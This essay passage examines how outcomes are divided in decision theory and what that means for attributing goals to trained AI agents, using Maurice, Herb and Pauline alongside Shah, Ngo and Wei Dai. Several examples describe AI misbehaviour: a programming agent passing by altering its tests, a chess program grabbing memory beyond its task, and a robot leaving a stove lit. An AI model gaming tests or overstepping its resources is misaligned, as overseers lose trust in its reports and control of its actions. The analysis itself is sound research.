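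Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because cities bore him. He prefers Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because he thinks it would be cowardly to turn down the mountains and stay in. He doesn't think it cowardly to choose Rome over the mountains, because that choice strikes him as cultured. These preferences form a cycle, so they can't be represented by assigning one utility to each of the three options.

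The circle disappears if we divide "home" into two outcomes. Staying at home involves cowardice if the alternative was mountaineering, but not if it was Rome. Maurice can then rank home without cowardice first, Rome second, mountaineering third and home with cowardice last.

This seems a fair account of Maurice, but the same method works for anyone. Filipović's second example is Herb, an investor whose only objective is a higher return. He prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he hates the idea of buying certain shares when certain others are on offer. We can divide "Fiat" just as we divided "home". In general, if someone chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, the following ranking fits:

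A (when the alternative is B) ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A (when the alternative is C)

If we can divide outcomes however we like, transitivity rules out no pattern of choices. Shah's construction makes any policy optimal by including everything the agent did in the outcome. To satisfy transitivity, it is enough to include the option the agent turned down.

### Which differences is it rational to care about?

Broome's rule is that two outcomes are different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. In another version, we may divide outcomes as finely as we like, but rationality requires indifference between them unless some fact justifies a preference. If staying at home really is cowardly, that fact makes it worse, so Maurice may treat it as a separate outcome.

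In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), Broome uses the rule to argue against a view that goes back to David Hume. Moderate Humeans think that no preference is irrational on its own, not even preferring the destruction of the world to a scratched finger, but that some combinations of preferences are. Broome argues that this position is unstable because transitivity doesn't constrain anyone's choices without a rule for dividing outcomes, and such a rule implies that some preferences are irrational on their own.

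Filipović argues that the rule is hard to apply. Suppose that if Maurice stayed at home, he would watch a documentary about mountains and feel silly for having refused to visit real ones. If feeling silly justifies dividing the outcome, it is unclear why Herb's hatred of certain pairings doesn't. But if feeling silly doesn't justify it, it is unclear why Maurice should follow a rule that ignores something he minds. We would have to know whether it is rational for him to mind before we could decide whether feeling silly makes the outcome worse.

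James Dreier, who also worried that dividing outcomes finely makes the axioms trivial, looked for a remedy in Maurice's other preferences. If Maurice ranks home without cowardice above Rome, and Rome above mountaineering, transitivity requires him to prefer home without cowardice to mountaineering. He can never face that choice, because staying at home is cowardly when the alternative is mountaineering. But he can imagine it, and if he finds that he would still rather go mountaineering, his preferences are intransitive after all.

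The axioms then constrain preferences again, but these include some that no behaviour could reveal. Dreier would ask Maurice whether he cares about the relation between the two options. If Maurice simply hadn't noticed that his choices were circular, he would count as irrational.

Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, objects that this test can examine the wrong outcome. His character Mauricette makes the same three choices as Maurice for different reasons. She loves skiing and prefers Rome to the mountains, but going to Rome when she could have stayed at home makes her homesick. Rome is therefore the outcome to divide. If we ask Mauricette to imagine choosing between staying at home when the alternative was Rome and going mountaineering, she picks mountaineering and fails Maurice's test, although her preferences make sense.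 Dreier could test every such comparison, but Mamou thinks this would demand too much of anyone making a decision.

Filipović objects that Herb could easily have all the imaginary preferences the test requires. This objection is serious for learned agents. Suppose a network scores each option and takes the one with the highest score, where the scores may depend on what else is on offer. Researchers could compare its score for "home when the alternative is Rome" with its score for mountaineering, so they wouldn't have to rely on imagination. But ranking options by numerical score can't produce a cycle. If we count an option as a different one whenever the alternatives differ, every network of this kind therefore passes the test, including one that chooses shares exactly as Herb does.

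### Properties that move the agent

*Money-Pump Arguments* defines a final outcome as a description of the world that captures everything the agent cares about. Mamou thinks decision theory takes such a description for granted and that a separate theory should explain how to find it.

In Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory, we can at least move between coarse and fine descriptions without changing the value of any option. The value of a coarse outcome is the average value of its finer versions, weighted by their probabilities:

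V(home) = V(home, not cowardly) × P(not cowardly | home) + V(home, cowardly) × P(cowardly | home)

Suppose Maurice values staying home at 10 if it isn't cowardly and 0 if it is, Rome at 6, and mountaineering at 4. Staying home is then worth 10 when the alternative is Rome, because there is no chance of cowardice, and 0 when the alternative is mountaineering, because cowardice is certain. His choices looked circular because we used one name for something whose value changed. But as Mamou points out, we can't tell from the formula whether cowardice is one of the things he cares about.

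In *Decision Theory and Folk Psychology* (1991), Philip Pettit proposed looking at the properties of outcomes. Mamou illustrates this view with John, who wants to see a film tonight but knows that going would disappoint his mother, so the same outcome attracts him because of one property and puts him off because of another. Pettit held that our everyday understanding of people tells us which properties matter, though Mamou finds his argument for this unconvincing. That understanding is an even weaker guide to learned agents, since few people would have guessed that a maze agent was looking for high values in the green channel.

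Dietrich and List (2016), in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*, turn the idea into a model that an observer can test. It has three parts:

- a set of properties that might matter, which the observer chooses;
- a function M, which gives the properties that matter to the agent in each context K;
- a ranking of bundles of properties.

If P(x, K) is the bundle of all the listed properties that option x has in context K, the agent perceives x as

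x_K = P(x, K) ∩ M(K)

These are the properties of x that matter to the agent in that context. The agent chooses the option whose bundle it ranks highest.

In their example, Pauline chooses from a basket of fruit. She likes large fruit, but out of politeness she avoids taking the last fruit of any kind. From two small apples and one big banana, she takes an apple, because she ranks "small and polite" above "big". William makes the same choices unless the basket contains chocolate-covered fruit, whose smell makes him forget to be polite. If someone adds a small chocolate-covered pear, he takes the banana.

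The observer's account of these choices can be wrong. Suppose the list of properties includes only size, politeness and the presence of chocolate. Two small apples in the same basket then have the same properties, so if Pauline always takes the one on the left, the account fails. The observer also has to point to a difference between two baskets to claim that William forgets his manners when choosing from one but not the other.

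An observer could make the account fit by adding "on the left" to the list of properties, but with enough additions it would fit any choices. Dietrich and List therefore reject including every logically possible property. They compare choosing the properties to choosing the variables for a statistical analysis, where one can be permissive within reason. On this approach, the description is a hypothesis about the agent, though the observer still has to judge which properties are worth considering.

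### Agents with alien goals

Suppose a trained household robot cares which way cup handles point. It sometimes leaves a floor half cleaned to turn a cup's handle north, and it turns the cup back if someone moves it. Most people would say there is no reason to care about this. Broome's rule would then either treat two kitchens that differ only in their cup handles as the same outcome or require the robot to be indifferent between them.

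If we leave the handles out of the description, the robot seems to prefer a clean floor on some days and a half-clean one on others for no apparent reason, but including them lets us predict what it will do each day. Broome's rule may give us grounds to call the robot irrational, but it doesn't stop the robot from having the preference. To explain or predict its behaviour, we need the distinctions it makes. Filipović notes that an agent doesn't benefit, by its own standards, from a rule that ignores something it cares about. So we can't assume that a more capable robot would adopt Broome's rule.

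Some rules of rationality don't depend on the agent's goals. *Can a Humean be moderate?* describes one that Hume recognised. If you prefer the result of action A to the result of action B, and have no preference between the actions apart from their results, it is irrational to prefer doing B. This rule applies to the robot with the cups as well as to Maurice. But it rules out nothing if we can say that the agent cares about the actions themselves, as in Shah's construction for the twitching robot.

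Filipović concludes that rules based on the agent's own interests are too permissive, while stricter rules need a further theory of what agents ought to care about. He suggests that we could stop dividing outcomes more finely and accept that transitivity is required only in some domains. For example, we might require Herb to choose transitively among shares, because he is investing for a higher return, without requiring transitivity of Maurice. A learned agent has no domain like this given in advance, but training does score it by some standard.

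### Distinctions that optimisation processes draw

In the discussion of Ngo's essay, Wei Dai suggested deriving outcomes from the differences that might matter to optimisation processes. Under this proposal, two trajectories of the world count as the same outcome exactly when no optimisation process is likely to distinguish between them in any way, and utility can depend only on the outcome.

This rules out Shah's utility function for the robot that twitches left, right, right. If the exact sequence is unlikely to matter to any optimisation process, all eight sequences belong to the same class and must have the same utility, so no function can give the highest value to "left, right, right" alone. If nothing else about the trajectories differs, only constant functions remain, so the robot doesn't maximise anything.

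The robot might still maximise something coarser. Suppose it could also stand still, and battery use matters to some process. If every twitch uses the same amount of power, the robot maximises battery use. Most policies don't, so this attribution is informative about the robot.

But the classes depend on which processes exist. If the only relevant process is sensitive to which room the robot ends up in, then four of the eight policies for the two-room robot whose wheels never slip pass the earlier test, as long as different outcomes must have different values. If someone elsewhere builds a process that is sensitive to the number of switches, the partition must also separate outcomes by that number, and six policies pass. The two extra policies now count as coherent even though the robot hasn't changed.

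The word "likely" also causes the difficulty that thresholds caused for telic states. Processes may be unlikely to distinguish A from B, or B from C, but likely to distinguish A from C.

Shah replies that this kind of argument rests on empirical facts. He agrees that nobody would build an AI with a really strange utility function, but regards this as a fact about people or, more generally, about the processes that build agents. He doesn't think coherence theorems help much when arguing from such facts about which goals to expect. Wei Dai answers that Yudkowsky's claim can still reasonably be read in a way that avoids Shah's objection.

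They can both be right. With Wei Dai's partition, the claim that an agent is coherent can be false, a possibility Shah had found missing. But the theorem doesn't establish which distinctions optimisation processes draw, or whether they produce agents that are coherent relative to those distinctions. Yudkowsky's 2026 argument that training removes circular preferences was likewise about what training does.

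### A grader that sees only pass or fail

We could limit the partition to the process that trained the agent. Suppose a grader looks at the two-room robot only after its second choice, and passes it if it is in room 0. The robot always starts in room 0. Four of its eight policies pass every time:

| First choice | Second choice in room 0 | Second choice in room 1 | A goal that fits all three choices |
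|---|---|---|---|
| stay | stay | stay | As few switches as possible |
| stay | stay | switch | Being in room 0 |
| switch | stay | switch | Being in room 0 |
| switch | switch | switch | As many switches as possible |

The grader distinguishes only between rooms, but it gives full marks to a robot that switches as often as possible. Training with this grader could produce any of the four policies, depending on other factors such as the network's design and randomness in training.

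Now suppose that in one run out of ten, someone carries the robot to the other room after its first choice. The robots in the first and last rows then pass only 90% of the time, while the other two still always pass. The grader draws the same distinction as before, but training now tends to favour robots whose goal is to be in room 0 because of the new situations.

An agent can also ignore a distinction its grader draws. The CoinRun agent treated two endings alike if both were at the far right, even if only one included the coin. So an agent's distinctions may be finer than the grader's, coarser, or different altogether.

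The grader's description may also merge outcomes that people want to keep apart. Suppose an automatic test checks a programming agent's work. Fixing the program and altering the test can both earn a pass, so an agent that always fixes the program and one that always alters the test maximise the same thing under the grader's description. Wei Dai's wider partition separates the two because people care about the difference, but it also includes every distinction that any other process is likely to make.

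Training may even favour a habit because of something that neither the grader nor the agent represents. One commenter on Shah's essay imagined a chess program that learns how widely to search. If its search uses up the computer's memory, the operating system may shut down other programs to free some. The chess program can then search more positions and win more often, so training could reinforce using up memory early in the game. The grader would record only wins and losses, and the program would represent only chess. The example is speculative. Another commenter replied that it shows the importance of implementation details that general theorems about maximisers leave out.

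### Features that people find important

Ngo noted that people don't usually count two outcomes as different because of the exact pattern of static on a television or the moment at which some leaves rustled. He concluded that saying highly optimised agents appear coherent is substantive only if we distinguish outcomes by the features that humans consider important, leaving out features that extend over time.

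Human importance is a natural standard for choosing a description if we want to know how an AI system will affect people, though a description limited to important features can leave out the causes of important events. If the household robot did nothing but turn cups, most people wouldn't need a description that included the handles. But if it sometimes leaves a pan on a lit stove to turn a cup, they need to know about the handles to predict a fire, even though they don't care about the handles themselves.

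### Predicting choices in new situations

On a more pragmatic view, a description is good if the goals we state in it predict what the agent will do in new situations. Fernandez used a similar standard to decide whether to treat a system as a maximiser. Unlike Lewis's ranking of natural properties, the predictive standard favours describing the maze agent's goal in terms of the green channel, because that description predicts its choices.

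Dietrich and List show how describing options by their properties can let us predict choices the agent has never faced. If we know only that Pauline ranks apples above bananas, we can't say what she will do with mangoes. But if we have seen her take an apple from a basket of two small apples and one big banana, we can predict that she will take a mango from a basket of two small mangoes and one big coconut, because the two baskets offer the same bundles of properties.

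We can make bolder predictions by ignoring properties that don't seem to matter to the agent. Another of their characters, Bonnie, cares only about size. Suppose we have seen her take the banana from a basket of one small apple and one big banana. Adding a second small apple makes it polite to take an apple. A cautious observer can't predict her choice, because the bundles have changed. An observer who thinks Bonnie cares only about size predicts she will take the banana again. Dietrich and List prove that the accuracy of each kind of prediction depends on whether certain patterns in the observed choices continue in new contexts.

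We can compare the robots with full marks in the same way. Suppose we have watched a robot stay in room 0 for both of its choices. If someone carries it to room 1 after its first choice in another run, it will go back if its goal is to be in room 0, but stay there if its goal is to switch as little as possible. This test can show that one of these descriptions predicts better, whereas asking only whether some utility function fits couldn't favour either. However, we still have to decide which new situations to test, and some rival goals, like being in the hall, will predict the same behaviour as ours in all of them.

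Some accounts of what an agent cares about make the same predictions but attribute different motives to the agent. Dietrich and List discuss the attraction effect, in which adding a clearly inferior option makes people more likely to choose the option that beats it. For example, a job may become more attractive when another job on offer has a lower salary and a heavier workload. On one account, people always care about how many of the available jobs a given job beats. On another, the properties they care about change with the options, and each time they care about beating those particular jobs. Both accounts can fit exactly the same choices, so someone who only wants to predict which job a person will take can use either. Dietrich and List say of a similar pair of accounts that choosing between them depends on what the agent truly cares about, which is a psychological question.

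### Can different purposes lead to different true attributions?

Decision theory may need different interpretations for different uses. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, José Luis Bermúdez's *Decision Theory and Rationality* considers treating utility as a measure of how good outcomes really are. On this interpretation, the theory can assess whether new choices are rational. But Bermúdez argues that it can't guide action, because people can't use the real goodness of outcomes directly in their reasoning.

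Observers with different purposes can also make different true claims about the same agent. An owner who wants to know where to find the robot that always switches rooms will describe it by room, while a mechanic who wants to know when its wheels will wear out will count switches, so only the mechanic will call it a maximiser. The mechanic's purpose is a reason to count switches, but it doesn't make the claim true. If the robot always stayed where it was, the claim that it maximised switching would be false, however useful it was to believe.

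Observers do disagree if they expect different behaviour in the same situation. Suppose one says the robot in the first row of the table wants to be in room 0, and expects it to return if someone carries it to room 1. Another says it wants to avoid switching, and expects it to stay. They can't both be right about what it will do, and they can't resolve the disagreement by saying they have different purposes.

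A true attribution can also mislead someone with a different purpose. A developer who wants to know whether a programming agent completes its assignments may correctly report that it maximises its chance of passing the tests. A company deciding whether to let the agent change its payment system needs to know whether the agent passes by fixing programs or by altering the tests, and both count as passing under the developer's description.
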